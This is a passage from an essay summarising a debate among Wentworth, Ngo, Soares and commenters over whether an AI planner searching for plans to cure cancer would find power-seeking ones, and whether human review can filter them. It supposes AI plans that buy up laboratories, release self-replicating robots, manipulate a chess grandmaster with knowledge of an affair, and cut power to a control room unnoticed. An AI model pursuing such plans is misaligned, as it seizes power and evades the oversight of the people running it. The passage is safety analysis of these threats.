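This argument applies whether an agent carries out the plans or a program only prints them, because it is about the list of plans. Wentworth thinks the difficulty lies in the search itself, and that people are mistaken to locate it in an AI that decides and acts. Hard problems need powerful plans, and nobody knows how to specify a search for powerful plans that excludes the ones that kill everyone. If he is right, leaving the planner's hardware out of its model gives little protection. A plan to buy up half of a country's laboratories is on the list whether or not the planner knows which computer it runs on.

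Richard Ngo, who had argued with Yudkowsky about how much a scientific system must know about itself, replied in the comments by replacing "cure cancer" with a series of other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster and solving the Riemann hypothesis to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for each task. It clearly fails for chess, since programs beat grandmasters without seizing any resources, but Ngo was willing to suppose that it works for taking over the galaxy. Its structure therefore can't show whether it works for curing cancer, and the post includes nothing else that does.

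Much like the Utrecht post on chess programs, several commenters answered that chess is safe because the program searches only legal moves. Another commenter imagined an oracle that could give any advice likely to lead to a win. Its best advice might be to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went, because he would then realise that somebody knows about his affair and would lose on purpose. This is a good argument for narrow models, because a program that represents only the board can't find this plan.

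Ngo accepted that a system with broader abilities would do better by using such tricks. But he argued that a system can play chess very well without them, so training for chess doesn't have to produce one that uses them. Cancer research might be similar. Humans are poorly suited to many kinds of abstract thinking, so a system might surpass them at medical research while being much worse at gaining power. He granted that this stops being reassuring once a system could easily take over anyway. But he wanted to know what the first system able to do a useful job would be like, and the examples of chess and the galaxy don't help much in predicting that.

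### Plans that need someone to do the thinking

Nate Soares also argued that a complete plan can be very large. Suppose a cure takes 20 experiments, each with three possible results, and the best next experiment depends on all the results so far. A complete plan would need to cover about 3.5 billion sequences of results. People also change how they think about a problem when an experiment surprises them, and a planner writing a complete plan would have to do that thinking in advance for every surprise.

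The natural way to shorten the plan is to include something that reasons as the results come in. Soares expects an oracle working on a hard enough problem to find no plan, run out of time or memory, ask for continual observations and give one obscure instruction at a time, or recommend running such a reasoner. In the last two cases, people need to ensure that the oracle or the reasoner is safe. A reasoner that runs a laboratory for years will need to know about its overseers, like any AI system that does research. So even if the oracle's model leaves out overseers, its plan could introduce a reasoner whose model includes them, as with the planner's helper.

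Soares was less certain about cancer than Wentworth was in his version of the argument. He thought an enormous amount of fast trial and error might be enough to cure it. He was confident that the problem applied to tasks that would change the whole strategic situation around AI, and he knew of none that seemed easy enough to avoid it.

The best case for a limited planner comes from a different comment and depends on what the planner is allowed to output. If the output is a chemical mixture that a doctor injects into a patient, a power-seeking plan would have to be something like a swarm of tiny robots that takes over the world and then researches a cure. That needs a huge number of parts to work together, so the search is far more likely to find an ordinary drug, or a poison that kills both the cancer and the patient. Modelling half of society would also take much more computation than modelling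 one body, so it would be easier to notice.

If the output is instead a program that people upload to a server, the planner has to gain a lot of influence before it can treat anyone, and the step from there to seeking more power is much smaller. The commenter concluded that some tasks are safe because their output is narrow, but that broader ones are so profitable that people will build general agents anyway. The point about narrow outputs is fairly reassuring about the drug planner described earlier.

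### Checking the plans

People could also read the plans and reject the bad ones. Wentworth objected that people imagine asking for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable, whereas good plans may be extremely rare. One commenter wasn't worried by rarity, because picking out a plan that is one in 10 billion takes about 33 bits of information, compared with about 7 for one in 100. If people can tell good plans from bad, they can train a network to imitate their judgement and use it to guide the search.

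The reply was that careful judgement is slow. If one plan in 100 million is good and a person needs 10 hours to judge each, finding a single good one takes about 100,000 years. The first commenter answered that people can improve the search step by step, without waiting for a perfect plan, by saying which of two bad plans is better or which part of a plan is wrong. Researchers have trained a simulated robot to do a backflip this way, by asking people which of two attempts looked more like one. The commenter also conceded that 33 bits was much too optimistic and that the real number might be between 1,000 and 100,000.

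Mistakes by the judges matter more as good plans get rarer. Another commenter supposed that a judge wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million. If there are 100 harmful plans for every good one, the judge approves about 10,000 good plans for each harmful one. If there are 10^50, the judge approves 10^44 harmful plans for each good one. Judges can check twice and combine several sources of information, but the checks aren't independent, since a plan that fools one reviewer is likely to fool a similar one.

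If a planner's world model leaves out its operators, its forecasts won't include any harm to them, however large. This makes its plans harder to review. For example, the forecast for a plan that cuts power to the control room would include the expected output but no warning, so reviewers would have to identify the harm using their own model.
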